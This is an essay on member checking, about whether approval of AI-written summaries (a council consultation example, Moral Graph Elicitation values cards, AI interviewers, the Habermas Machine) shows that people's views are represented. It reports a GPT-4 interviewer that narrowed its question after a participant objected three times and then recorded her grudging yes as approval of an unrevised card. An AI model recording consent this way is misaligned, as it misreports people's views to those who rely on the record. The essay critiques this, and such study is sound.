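# Asking people whether an AI-written summary represents their views

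## Member checking and its use with AI-written text

Participant verification means asking people whether a text reporting their views represents them, before anyone uses it. Qualitative researchers have done this since the 1980s and call it member checking. Organisers of public consultations now do it too, as do projects that collect the public's values to guide AI systems. In these newer settings, a language model often writes the summary that a researcher would once have written, and the organisers treat participants' answers as evidence of whether it represents their views.

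In an invented case, a town council proposes to close Mill Lane, which runs past a primary school, to cars during the morning drop-off, and asks residents to comment online. One resident, Ruth, writes: "I'd back closing Mill Lane in the mornings if the number 9 bus can still get through. My mother lives at the far end and can't walk to the next stop. Last time the council moved a bus route it never moved it back." A few seconds later, she sees a model's summary: "This resident supports closing Mill Lane during school drop-off and highlights the importance of accessible public transport for older people." Underneath is the question "Does this represent you?", and Ruth presses yes.

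The check has five steps: Ruth gives her views, the model summarizes them, she makes her comparison, she answers, and the council adopts the summary. The council has a record of every step except the comparison. Only Ruth knows what she compared the summary with. It may have been her three sentences, if they were still on the screen, her memory of them, or what she thinks about buses. To adopt the summary, the council might print it in a report, count it in a tally of supporters, or feed it with 900 others to a model that writes one statement for the whole town. In each case, the council's officers will from then on read the summary instead of Ruth's own words.

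That matters because the summary leaves out the condition Ruth placed on her support. It replaces what she said about the number 9 bus, her mother and the council's poor record with a remark about older people in general. If the council closes the lane and reroutes the bus, its records will list Ruth as a supporter and show that she approved the summary.

### What Ruth's yes could mean

Here, "approval" means any positive answer to the check, whether the person says yes, as Ruth did, gives a high rating, or accepts a draft without edits. Ruth's yes could reflect several different judgements.

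She may have judged fidelity, which is how well the text conveys what she meant, whether or not she likes the writing. Perhaps she read "supports closing Mill Lane" and mentally filled in the condition about the bus because it is obvious to her. Her yes is then sincere but mistaken about fidelity, because an officer who has never met her will not fill in the condition.

Or she may have judged agreement, meaning whether she accepts what the text contains. Hardly anyone would deny that accessible transport for older people is important. Ruth wrote about one bus and one stop, but if the council asks whether she stands behind the general remark, she can honestly say that she does, because people agree with many statements they have never made.

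Preference is another separate judgment, about whether Ruth would rather have the council read this text than another, such as her own comment. She typed her comment on a phone, while the summary sounds as if somebody the council would listen to wrote it. She may press yes for that reason, even though she noticed that the summary leaves out the bus.

People may also reject a summary that accurately reports what they said. Suppose the model had correctly written that Ruth would support the closure only if the number 9 kept running, and that she did not trust the council to restore a route. She might still reject the summary because she has since learned that the number 9 does not use Mill Lane and has changed her view, or because her distrust looks rude in print. The council would be wrong to conclude from her answer that the summary was inaccurate.

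Some of this depends on how the organisers word the question. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* (Rolfe, Ramsden and colleagues, 2018) suggests two questions that health researchers can ask the patients they work with. One is "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?", which checks fidelity to what the patient meant. The other is whether patients see themselves or their experiences in the findings. A patient can truthfully say yes to the second question if a finding happens to fit her life, even if she never told the researcher anything like it. "Does this represent you?" could mean either question, and Ruth has to choose an interpretation without realising it.

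### Where member checking comes from

Member checking grew out of a long argument over how to judge research that does not measure anything. Laboratory and survey researchers ask whether a result is reliable, meaning it would come out the same again, and valid, meaning it captures what it claims to. Many interviewers thought neither test fitted their work. In the 1980s Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln offered a parallel standard, trustworthiness. *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research* lists its four aspects as credibility, transferability, dependability and confirmability. Credibility is confidence that the findings are true from the participants' point of view. Transferability concerns whether the findings hold in similar places, dependability whether the researcher worked consistently, and confirmability whether the findings come more from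 the participants than from the researcher's bias.

The main purpose of member checking is to establish credibility. In their 1985 book, Lincoln and Guba called it the "most crucial technique" for doing so. *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* (Lane and Bourdo, 2026) quotes this line and observes that most later works on qualitative methods mention the practice only in passing, if at all. In an interview study, the same person often asks the questions and interprets the answers, so her beliefs can influence both, and the people she interviewed are best placed to notice. A teaching outline from the University of Connecticut adds that the check corrects errors, brings in extra information, and puts the respondent on record. Having the respondent on record protects the researcher, and it protects the council in Ruth's case in the same way.

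The practice takes several forms, which *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) examines one at a time. The form used determines what a participant's agreement can confirm.

In transcript return, the researcher sends people the word-for-word record of their interview. Their approval is evidence that the interview was transcribed accurately, but Birt and colleagues point out that it doesn't support the analysis that comes afterwards.

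An interview summary is a condensed account of one conversation, which the researcher writes in their own words and sends back to the person interviewed. Ruth's check used this kind of summary. If the person approves it, their approval can cover the researcher's interpretation, because the researcher chose what to keep.

In a follow-up interview, the researcher brings the participant's transcript, or an early analysis of their material, and asks them to confirm or change it. Birt and colleagues describe a study by Doyle in which older women used this second meeting to remove and add material, developing new meanings with the researcher, as Doyle wanted. A researcher who only wanted to check whether she had understood the first interview would find it hard to separate that check from the new material.

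Synthesised findings are results that the researcher has pooled across all participants. Birt and colleagues used this form of member checking in a study of 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. They prepared a four-page report of the themes, with illustrative quotations and space for comments, for participants to read several months after their interviews. They wanted to know whether the results resonated with each patient's experience. This hardly tests fidelity to any one patient's words, since a theme drawn from 63 people need not match what any of them said.

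### What participants send back

In member checking, participants mostly tell researchers that they were understood correctly. Peek, Luijkx and colleagues (2017), in *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, visited 33 people in one Dutch city, nearly all over 70, to learn how they came to acquire new devices. The team interviewed each person three times and sent a summary after each interview, about a hundred summaries in all. One participant felt that the researchers had misinterpreted her, so they discussed it with her and took it into account in the analysis. Nobody else had any remarks.

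In the summer of 2015, a year or more after the last interviews, the team made an extra round of home visits to tell people what it had concluded about them, including how they seemed to differ from the other participants. Of the 33 participants, 25 took part; the rest had died, were too ill, or had lost contact. All 25 recognised themselves very well. Some added details, but none of these altered the conclusions. This check is more demanding than a letter because the researchers presented specific claims about each person to them in person. But it was also the team's fourth visit, and it is hard to contradict visitors in your own home who have taken an interest in your life since 2012.

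*Clinician perspectives on the process of change* (White, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from twelve staff of an Australian day programme for adolescents with eating disorders. Everyone received a short summary of the themes by email. Ten replied that it matched their experience, two did not reply, and none asked for a change. However, two of the paper's authors were also participants, and one of them leads the team. Their own replies may be among the ten, and some of the others were in effect judging their team leader's study.

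Other studies fit the pattern. *Giving an account of patients' experience* describes a study of people with hip and knee osteoarthritis. The researchers sent out a one-page summary of the themes, and every participant agreed with it. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, 15 participants each received a printed transcript in a sealed envelope and had a week to correct it. Twelve confirmed it without changes, three made small clarifications, and none removed anything.

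Near-unanimous approval may mean that the researchers understood people well, which is likely enough after hours of careful interviewing. Or it may mean that the check is poor at catching misunderstandings, and people would have replied in nearly the same way to a bad summary. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to know beforehand which summaries were wrong.

Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, counted the changes people made to transcripts of their own interviews. They had interviewed 51 officials, health-system leaders, clinical experts and advocates about cancer-screening policy in five Canadian provinces. The interviewer compared each transcript with the recording, then emailed it to the interviewee and invited corrections. Twenty-two people responded, 16 with revisions and six to say they had none. The researchers sorted each change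 into one of six categories.

| What the interviewee did | Changes |
|---|---|
| Corrected a transcription error or omission | 39 |
| Added a missing detail, such as a name | 11 |
| Corrected a detail given wrongly in the interview | 6 |
| Reworded or tidied a statement | 204 |
| Removed a statement | 39 |
| Added a new statement | 43 |

Of the 342 changes, 56 concern errors or missing details. The 204 rewordings seem to be largely a matter of preference. Several interviewees told the team that they were uncomfortable with the grammar of their transcribed speech, and three people made 130 of the rewordings. The 39 removals were generally of opinions, seemingly because people no longer wanted to defend a remark, or at least did not want it on file. The people who reviewed their transcripts were engaged, but they mostly made changes for reasons other than accuracy. Most of those who sent revisions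 left a transcript that no longer matched the conversation. Hagens and colleagues concluded that the gain in accuracy probably does not justify the exercise, and that a researcher who wants accuracy should check the recording and then ask particular interviewees specific questions.

More than half of the 51 never responded, and some of those who returned revisions admitted that they had not read carefully because the transcript was too long. Interest was lower still in *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, where two of the 15 interviewees offered a copy of their transcript wanted one. John Lane, a co-author of Lane and Bourdo's article, spent nine months observing a primary school and then sent each participant a write-up that usually ran past 20 pages. He seldom heard back. Sometimes researchers ask very few people. In *Experiences of rehabilitation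 exercise during the transition from hospital to home*, a study of older patients after lung cancer surgery, two participants reviewed the interview summaries for the study.

Participants do sometimes disagree in ways that change the findings. For *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) took their preliminary results back to Pù Mát National Park in Vietnam, where they were studying the pressures that push people towards illegal hunting and similar offences. In 18 sessions with 88 villagers, park staff, conservation workers and academics, they showed pictures of these pressures in the order of importance suggested by earlier interviews. People rearranged the pictures and gave examples the researchers had not heard before. The team attributed this openness to the pictures, to trust built over repeated visits, and to the Vietnamese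 assistants who led the sessions. Officials had been present at some of the earlier interviews, which probably kept people quiet.

The Cedar Project, a study with Indigenous participants in British Columbia, took a similar approach. *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies* describes how six participants sat down with researchers to work on the themes using coloured markers and construction paper, and how the researchers then revised some concepts and merged others. In both projects, participants did more than confirm the findings, and they worked with a researcher beside them. This differs clearly from emailing participants a summary and inviting comments, though two projects are a small sample.

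In the Vietnamese study, 52 of the 88 participants had not taken part in the earlier fieldwork. They could say whether the findings fitted life around the park, but not whether the researchers had understood the original interviews.

### The dispute among methodologists

People who defend member checking usually argue first that it makes findings more accurate. COREQ, a checklist that many journals use for reports of qualitative studies, describes it as a way to make sure that the researcher's agenda does not obscure participants' own meanings. Birt and colleagues also argue that if a study is supposed to change how a clinic works, its participants should be able to find their experience somewhere in the results.

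Respect for participants is a separate reason for member checking, and it would apply even if the check never caught an error. Lane and Bourdo distinguish empirical trustworthiness, which is getting the account right, from relational trustworthiness, which is protecting people who have exposed themselves by taking part. Karmin Bourdo was the principal of the school that Lane observed, and the case study repeated what some of her teachers had said about her leadership. She read it within hours of receiving it, and over lunch some months later she corrected a few minor facts and said the rest was accurate. By then, Lane was worrying far more about whether she felt betrayed than about whether he had the story right. Hagens and colleagues make a related point about consent, since participants often have a formal right to withdraw what they said but can hardly use it on a text they have never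 seen. Seven of the Canadian interviewees used this right.

Another consideration is the power researchers hold over participants. Conservation scientists call it extractive research when researchers collect people's stories, leave, and interpret them alone. Rakowski and colleagues cite a review of 227 interview-based conservation studies, only 14% of which reported returning results to participants. Some people around Pù Mát told the team that nobody had come back with findings before.

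Critics doubt that participants can judge a researcher's analysis. In *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) list ten common misperceptions among journal editors and reviewers, one of which is that good qualitative research requires member checking. They write that participants are often poorly prepared to judge whether results are accurate, especially once the researcher has removed names and context and pooled the answers. The methodologist Janice Morse discourages the practice altogether. She thinks the researcher's grounding in theory has to outrank the participant's judgement of the analysis, and that a disagreement leaves the researcher in an awkward position with no rule for resolving it. The sociologist Howard Becker liked people to have the chance to read what he had written about them, but he also thought that the researcher's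 account should win in a conflict.

The Vietnamese sessions partly support this objection. Villagers found the theoretical language more difficult than park staff and academics did. But all the groups could discuss whether a particular hardship led people to break conservation rules, which was what the theory was about. How well people can judge pooled findings seems to depend a good deal on how the researcher presents them.

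Another objection is that participants revise their accounts. Nevedal and colleagues warn that people may ask to correct or remove material and so create a new perspective, which the researcher then has to reconcile with the old one. In the Canadian study, two interviewees deleted particularly important or controversial remarks, and the ethics protocol required the team to leave those remarks out of the analysis. Harding, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Because my brain isn't as active as it should be*, avoided the problem by not returning to their interviewees, who were 20 people with posterior cortical atrophy, a rare dementia that first damages vision, and 20 family carers. They feared that participants might misremember their original accounts or see things differently as the disease progressed, so they presented the findings to two regional support groups, whose members broadly agreed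 that the themes matched their own experience. However, agreement from people in the same situation cannot show that the team understood its own interviewees.

Researchers can also screen participants' corrections. In the HIV study, two researchers reviewed each correction and accepted it only if they agreed that it clarified the interview and did not add a new thought. This keeps new thoughts out of the record, but it gives the final decision to the researchers, whose interpretation the check was meant to test.

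Even writers who favor member checking worry that participants will defer to researchers. Birt and colleagues cite Sue Estroff's suggestion that patients may accept whatever a researcher says about them, much as they accept a doctor's decisions about treatment. In Vietnam, older men and community leaders often did most of the talking, while women and younger people held back, until the team split the groups by gender. Deference is not quite the same as acquiescence, the general habit of saying yes to questions, but both make people more likely to agree. Researchers may not mind such deference, and Lane admits that he secretly hopes participants will decline when he invites them to read his work.

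The objection about pooled findings does not apply to Ruth's summary on its own. It concerns one person and three sentences, and she is the best authority on what she meant by them. That objection applies fully once the council merges her summary with 900 others. The objection about revision is weaker in a consultation than in research, since a council presumably wants to know what residents think now, but the council still needs to know whether an edit corrects the model or reports a change of mind. The concern about deference applies in full, and the Canadian tally raises another, that people who do respond may focus on the wording.

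### When a model writes the text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from texts that researchers wrote or had transcribed. Nevedal and colleagues mention generative AI only at the end of their article, as a likely subject for future misperceptions. Deciding what applies to a model's summary therefore requires some inference from how Ruth's situation differs from that of a patient with a letter from a research team.

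The most obvious difference is scale, which has both an advantage and a drawback. Peek and colleagues needed pairs of researchers and three years of visits to summarise and check the views of 33 people. A model can summarise thousands of comments in an afternoon, and the organisers can ask every author about every summary at almost no extra cost, which is better than asking two participants to speak for a whole study. But in traditional member checking, a researcher reads the text before the participant does. The Canadian interviewer checked every transcript against the recording before anyone else saw it and caught the vast majority of the errors; the interviewees then made 39 further corrections. When a model writes 5,000 summaries, quite possibly no member of staff reads Ruth's before she does. She then has to catch the errors that both readings would have caught, and the record of member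 checking gives little reason to think that she can.

Showing people a summary quickly makes it easier for them to remember what they said. Participants in the melanoma study read about findings several months after they had spoken, and some of the Dutch participants waited more than a year for the final visit. Ruth sees her summary within seconds, and the council can show her own sentences beside it, which removes most of Harding and colleagues' concerns about recall and changing views. But she has less time to think. The HIV study gave people a week with a printed page, while Ruth has to get past the question to finish an online form.

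Fluency may matter more than either. People are embarrassed to see their hesitations and broken sentences in a verbatim transcript, so they start editing. A model's summary doesn't give them that reason to edit. Of the twelve Canadian interviewees who reworded something, eleven also supplied or corrected a factual detail, which fits the idea that irritation with the wording makes people read closely. The numbers are small, and three of the other four who sent revisions also fixed a detail, so this is at most a hint. Still, if an organiser replaced rough transcripts with polished summaries and people stopped sending corrections, the organiser could not conclude that the texts had become more faithful.

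The effects of having no researcher who was in the room are less predictable. An interviewer remembers the tone of a remark and can ask on the spot what it meant. Nevedal and colleagues prefer asking such clarifying questions during the interview to running a check afterwards. The model had only Ruth's three sentences. The council could have the model ask its own question, such as whether her support depends on the bus, and a question that specific would have brought out the missing condition far more reliably than "Does this represent you?" did. But the council cannot easily reproduce the trust that, according to Rakowski and colleagues, made people willing to contradict them.

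On the other hand, Ruth has no author to offend. Disagreeing is hard in an interview study partly because the person who wrote the text is sitting across the table, or is the participant's doctor or team leader. Ruth might find it easier to tell a machine that it has got her wrong. She might also assume that a machine that writes so well has understood her correctly, and defer to it as Estroff's patients defer to researchers. We can't tell from the studies of member checking which is more common.

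They do give an idea of what happens after a no. When the Dutch participant felt misinterpreted, the researchers talked to her about it and changed how they used her interview. If Ruth had pressed no, any response would have depended on the council having arranged for someone, or something, to ask her what was wrong.

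## Checking a text about one person's views

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for collecting the public's values to guide AI systems. A language model interviews someone, drafts a short text about what they care about, and asks whether the text is accurate and what they would change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) described the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tried it with 500 Americans. They hope developers will train models on the results, so a misreading of one participant could slightly affect how a chatbot answers other people.

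### How the model drafts a values card

Participants first choose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who sits at his computer instead of doing his homework. The third asks ChatGPT to describe the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. Participants write what ChatGPT should consider in its response, and GPT-4, prompted to act as an interviewer, then questions them.

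People usually begin with a rule, a goal or a slogan, and the interviewer has to find the value behind it. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice, provided that these matter to the person beyond the choice itself. Their example is picking a restaurant for a meal with a close friend. The person checks that the place is open for purely practical reasons, but considers whether it allows an intimate conversation because of what they care about in a friendship. If a participant offers a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing is behind it. If the participant is stuck, it can ask for a story from their own life, or ask about somebody they admire and what that person would pay attention to.

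Once the chatbot has a list of such things, a separate prompt turns them into a "values card". A card has a title, a one- or two-sentence summary, and a few lines, each naming something to attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all come from people who value honesty. "Epistemic Humility" is about claiming no more than the evidence supports. "Honest Exchange" is about noticing how the other person could misread one's words. "Embodied Authenticity" is about physical sensations, such as openness or constriction, that show whether one fully endorses what one says.

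This level of detail makes the check more informative. If the chatbot had offered all three people the single word "honesty", they would all have accepted it, and their approval would have been almost no evidence that it represented their views. A scientist who recognises herself in the first card may find the third one baffling, and can say so. Ruth had much less to disagree with in her summary, which mentioned accessible transport for older people.

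The participant can keep editing the card until they are satisfied. In theory, this is a much better check than Ruth's, because a participant who objects gets a reply and a chance to fix the text.

### A yes with a condition

Klingefjord and colleagues print one of the interviews in full. The participant had chosen the abortion question, and she first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred and it would be murder. The chatbot asked about decisions in her own life. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and how scared and worried she had been. She said that since then her faith had matured, and that she now thought more about how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance.

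The chatbot then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence". According to its summary, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The lines underneath listed situations in which those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

She replied, "Yes exactly," but only if the person is a Christian. Encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith, she said, would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, then asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. When it asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value.

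The missing condition is the same kind of error as Ruth's missing bus, except that this participant noticed it and objected three times. The transcript contains no revised card. The chatbot narrowed its question until she could say yes, then treated her yes as approval of the text she had objected to. Its assurance also seems to conflict with the purpose of the project, which was to combine everyone's cards into guidance for a model that other people would use. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that they tie each value to a context, so this card would only be used with religious users, but some of those users would be Muslims, which was her objection.

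She did not object to other differences between the card and her interview. The card mentions loyalty and blessing, which she never brought up. The feelings she named were fear and worry, and later confidence from reading the Bible. The card also omits the feelings of others, which she said she now considers, and the sanctity of life, which was her first point.

That last omission is deliberate. Klingefjord and colleagues want to record the value behind a person's opening position instead of the position itself, and they present this interview as a success. But this aim makes it harder to judge whether the card represents her faithfully. It might describe fairly how this woman makes decisions and still leave out what she came to say. Such an interview may also change a person's view while seeming only to clarify it. If that happened here, her approval of the card would be weak evidence that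 it represents the view she arrived with.

### The results of the trial

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited their 500 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished the process in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card, including people who had started from a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". This is a good result for the interviewing, but it only measures how many people ended up with a card.

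The main evidence about representation comes from a survey afterwards, in which 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues asked, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" and counted a 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 as agreement.

The values people "submitted" were on their own cards. The values they "voted for" came from a later stage, in which each participant read three short stories about a fictional person moving from one value to another and decided whether that person had become wiser. Most of these values had come from other participants' interviews. Someone whose own card was slightly wrong could therefore still give a 4 because she liked the values she had voted for.

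Even without the second half, the question measures whether people agree with the card more than whether it accurately reflects what they said. A father who spent his interview talking about discipline might also care about sparking his son's curiosity, and say so in the survey. The cut-off also matters, because a person who thinks her card is mostly right but lacks an important condition would probably choose 4, and so count as well represented.

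Participants did not rate everything highly, which supports the figure. Only 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% that they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Scores there were lower on every relevant question. So the survey can detect dissatisfaction. But the comparison is between a personal conversation and a long list of one-line statements, and people could well feel better represented by the conversation even if their cards contained mistakes.

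Klingefjord and colleagues also thought that strongly ideological people might feel the process was trying to convert them. They had a model rate how ideological each person's opening message was, and found no correlation with how well represented that person felt, which suggests otherwise. But about nine in ten people agreed that they were well represented, so the answers varied little and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

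No one in the trial saw a card that the researchers knew to be wrong. The nearest thing to it came about because the software reused cards. It compared each new card with those already in the collection, and if it judged that an existing card expressed the same value, it showed the participant that card and asked how well it represented them. The final collection had 85 cards for roughly 485 people. If every card went into it, then about 400 participants ended up with a card that had begun in somebody else's interview. (The "loyalty and blessing" on the religious participant's card may have come from an earlier interview too.)

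Of the people who received a reused card, 95% felt that it represented them well. The matching may have worked, since two cards counted as the same only if a person following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things. But people may also accept any card that is roughly in line with their views. The 95% fits both explanations because the software always chose the closest match it could find. Including cards with planted errors would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

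The other headline figure is that 89% of participants agreed their value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it beside one that people had voted wiser and one that they had voted less wise. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe an 89% figure differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. In either version, people are judging a ranking. They can find it fair, or prefer someone else's value to their own, without confirming that their card describes their own value accurately.

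Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories in the voting stage are susceptible to GPT-4's biases, because GPT-4 writes them from prompts designed to make the move from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway a participant. The team suggests that real accounts from participants' own chats might replace the generated stories in future. This caveat covers only the stories, but a model also chose the interview questions and worded the cards, so the same risk probably applies to those too.

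### Interviews that people rate and summaries that they don't

Researchers and companies now use models to interview many people, and they often ask the interviewees afterwards how it went. The answers are mostly favourable, but they are mostly about the conversation, and a good conversation can still lead to a bad summary. Ruth, for example, could have given the council's comment box full marks because it let her write exactly what she thought, even if a summary later misrepresented her views.

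*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews about migration policy with 571 people in Germany. Each person talked to a chatbot by text or voice for about ten minutes and then filled in a standard survey on the same subject. A large majority said that the conversation had captured their individual views much better than the survey. Many of them still preferred the standard survey for next time, particularly those who had typed their answers.

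The respondents gave these ratings before anyone analysed what they had said. Later, the researchers divided the transcripts into 16,034 segments, and a model proposed a topic and a type of argument for each one. Trained researchers checked the labels against a written set of rules and largely agreed with one another. This was a serious check, but neither it nor a respondent's praise for the conversation shows whether she would consider "border security" a fair label for what she said.

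Anthropic's interviews raise the same issue on a far larger scale. Anthropic (2025) introduced its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, with a test on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports on a second round, in which 80,508 people in 159 countries talked to the interviewer during one week in December. Anthropic's model Claude then classified the answers by what people most wanted from AI, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Anthropic says the findings help shape how it builds Claude, so a misclassified answer could matter in the same way as a faulty values card.

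The only description of the follow-up questions here is second-hand. *Anthropic Launches AI Interviewer*, a blog post by the vendor Perspective AI, reports that after the first test the vast majority of participants felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well. If that paraphrase is accurate, participants were rating the interview, and someone who gave it the top score might still have disagreed with how Claude later categorized her answer.

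Some systems avoid the problem by not writing a summary for the interviewee. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform that asks the questions and gives researchers the transcript. But the platform can rewrite a planned question to take account of an earlier answer, for example by opening with "You said that you mainly use AI to help with writing tasks". Interviewees who said something else can correct it immediately, while they still remember what they said. This resembles the clarifying questions that Nevedal and colleagues prefer to member checking. However, it covers only one point at a time, and a person thinking about the new question may not bother to correct a small mistake in how it begins.

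### A summary that interviewees could read

Among these AI-led interviews, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of interviewees seeing a summary. The study used two customised versions of ChatGPT, one to ask about refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, and the other to ask about using AI in Scrum, a way of organising team projects. Participants, all living in Brazil, spoke to the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes through their own accounts, then asked it for a structured summary and pasted that into an online form. The researchers analysed 66 submissions.

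Sixty of the 66 participants rated the experience positively, and 58 felt able to express their experiences and opinions. Thirty-one said they felt less pressure than they would with a human researcher, which gives some support to the idea that people might find it easier to contradict a machine. But 19 thought the chatbot was not sensitive enough to their answers, 18 found the interview too shallow, and only 13 said the follow-up questions had helped them give more detail. The chatbot also recorded one participant's cough as an answer. So people can rate an interview highly even when it misses a good deal of what they think, before the model has summarised anything.

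The questionnaire did not ask whether the summary was accurate. Participants could read it before they submitted it, but Gheyi and colleagues do not treat submission as a member check. What people submitted supports their caution. Five of the 66 did not paste in the expected summary. Three pasted part of the conversation, one pasted loose answers, and one pasted only a generic offer from the chatbot to organise some content. Two more submissions were about refactoring although the form recorded them as Scrum interviews, and either the form entry or the pasted text may be wrong.

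The form was partly to blame, since it asked for a "transcript" when the chatbot produced a summary. Still, one person had the chance to check a text that contained nothing they had said, and sent it anyway. One case in 66 is weak evidence about how carefully people read, but this error was much more obvious than a missing condition about a bus.

Neither Klingefjord and colleagues nor Gheyi and colleagues report how many people changed the draft they were given. The approvals would mean more if half the participants had edited their cards first than if nearly everyone had accepted the first version. Hagens and colleagues could sort the changes to their Canadian transcripts because they had both the original and returned versions. An organiser using a chatbot could easily do the same by saving the first draft and the conversation along with the text the person approves.

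Gheyi and colleagues advise researchers to validate AI-generated summaries whenever possible, because the summaries may omit, reorganise or alter details. They could not do this themselves because they had not systematically collected the full conversations, which limited what they could learn from the interviews. For example, people in the refactoring summaries often linked their confidence in changed code to the tests they run on it. Earlier research has documented the risk that such tests cover too little of the code, but this risk was not prominent in the summaries. Without the conversations, Gheyi and colleagues cannot tell whether the interviewees did not think of it or the model left it out.

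## Checking a statement written for a group

When the council merges Ruth's comment with 900 others and asks all 901 people about the resulting text, Ruth can no longer expect it to match what she said, because it also has to make room for neighbours who disagree with her. Suppose it reads, "Residents support closing Mill Lane during drop-off and want the council to look after people who rely on the bus." Ruth might approve because she thinks this is the most she will get from people who never take the number 9 bus. A father who wants the lane shut all day might approve for much the same reason. Both would be accepting a compromise, and the council could not tell from their ratings what either wanted.

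If Ruth says that a group statement does not represent her views, the statement may still be accurate, as with a summary of one person's comment. But she is in a poor position to judge the group statement's accuracy, because she knows what she wrote but has not read the other 900 comments.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is a system from Google DeepMind that writes statements for small groups. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Participants usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

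Each member first spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averages 65 words. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen, based on what that member wrote. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

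The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the members rate and rank themselves. The same voting rule, now applied to real rankings, selects one statement for the group. Each member privately writes a critique of it, and the system drafts new statements using the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. The members rate and rank these too. Finally, they choose between the winners from before and after the critiques.

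Writing critiques is the closest participants come to correcting the statement in this procedure, and the critiques do seem to improve it for the group. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To test whether members liked it only because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people. After writing their critiques, these people ranked statements from a version of the system that had received the critiques above statements from a version that had not. However, none of the ratings measured whether the revision dealt with a member's own objection.

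### What the ratings measure

Participants and outside raters answered several different questions about the statements, and few of them concern representation.

| What people judged | Who judged it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally agree with this statement?" | Group members | Agreement |
| Ranking of the statements by how far they agree with each | Group members | Agreement |
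| Quality of the argument, whatever their own opinion | Group members | Quality |
| Choice between the first and the revised winner | Group members | Preference |
| Whether their own opinion or the group's statement best expresses their current view | Group members | Preference, and to some extent representation |
| Whether the statement is a fair summary and includes the minority view | Outside raters | Representation of the group |

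The main results come from the questions about agreement and preference. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Members then saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, with no round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for length (its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). The mediators were amateurs, so we can't tell from this result how the machine compares with a professional.

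The developers trained the system to produce statements that people agree with. The second model learned from people's rankings to predict which statements they would favour, and the system uses those predictions to choose its output. High agreement therefore shows that the training worked, but it is poor evidence that the statement accurately reports everyone's views. A statement can gain agreement by leaving out a condition that matters to one member and irritates the other four.

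The outside raters came closer to testing representation. These 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion than those of the human mediators. The mediators were amateurs who could earn a bonus. But the team found no statistical difference on the two items that matter most for fidelity, which were whether the statement fairly summarized the opinions and whether it included the minority view. The article's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which presumably refers to the raters' sense that the statements were not one person's opinion.

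In the survey at the end of each round, participants chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current perspective in 66.6% of cases, and their own original opinion in 33.3%. This may be weaker evidence of representation than it seems, because in 60.3% of cases participants also said that their view had not changed. Even if everyone else chose the group statement, that leaves about 27% of all cases in which participants preferred the AI-written text to their own words although their view had stayed the same. Some of them may have found that it put their point better, and others may have liked that it included other group members' reasons.

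The groups' views also moved during the discussions, which complicates the check further. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap in each group between the percentage agreeing with a position and the percentage disagreeing. After the discussions, this gap had widened by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. So a member who approves the final statement may be approving a fair account of what she thinks after an hour with the AI, and the organisers should not cite her approval as evidence that the statement represents the opinion she wrote at the start.

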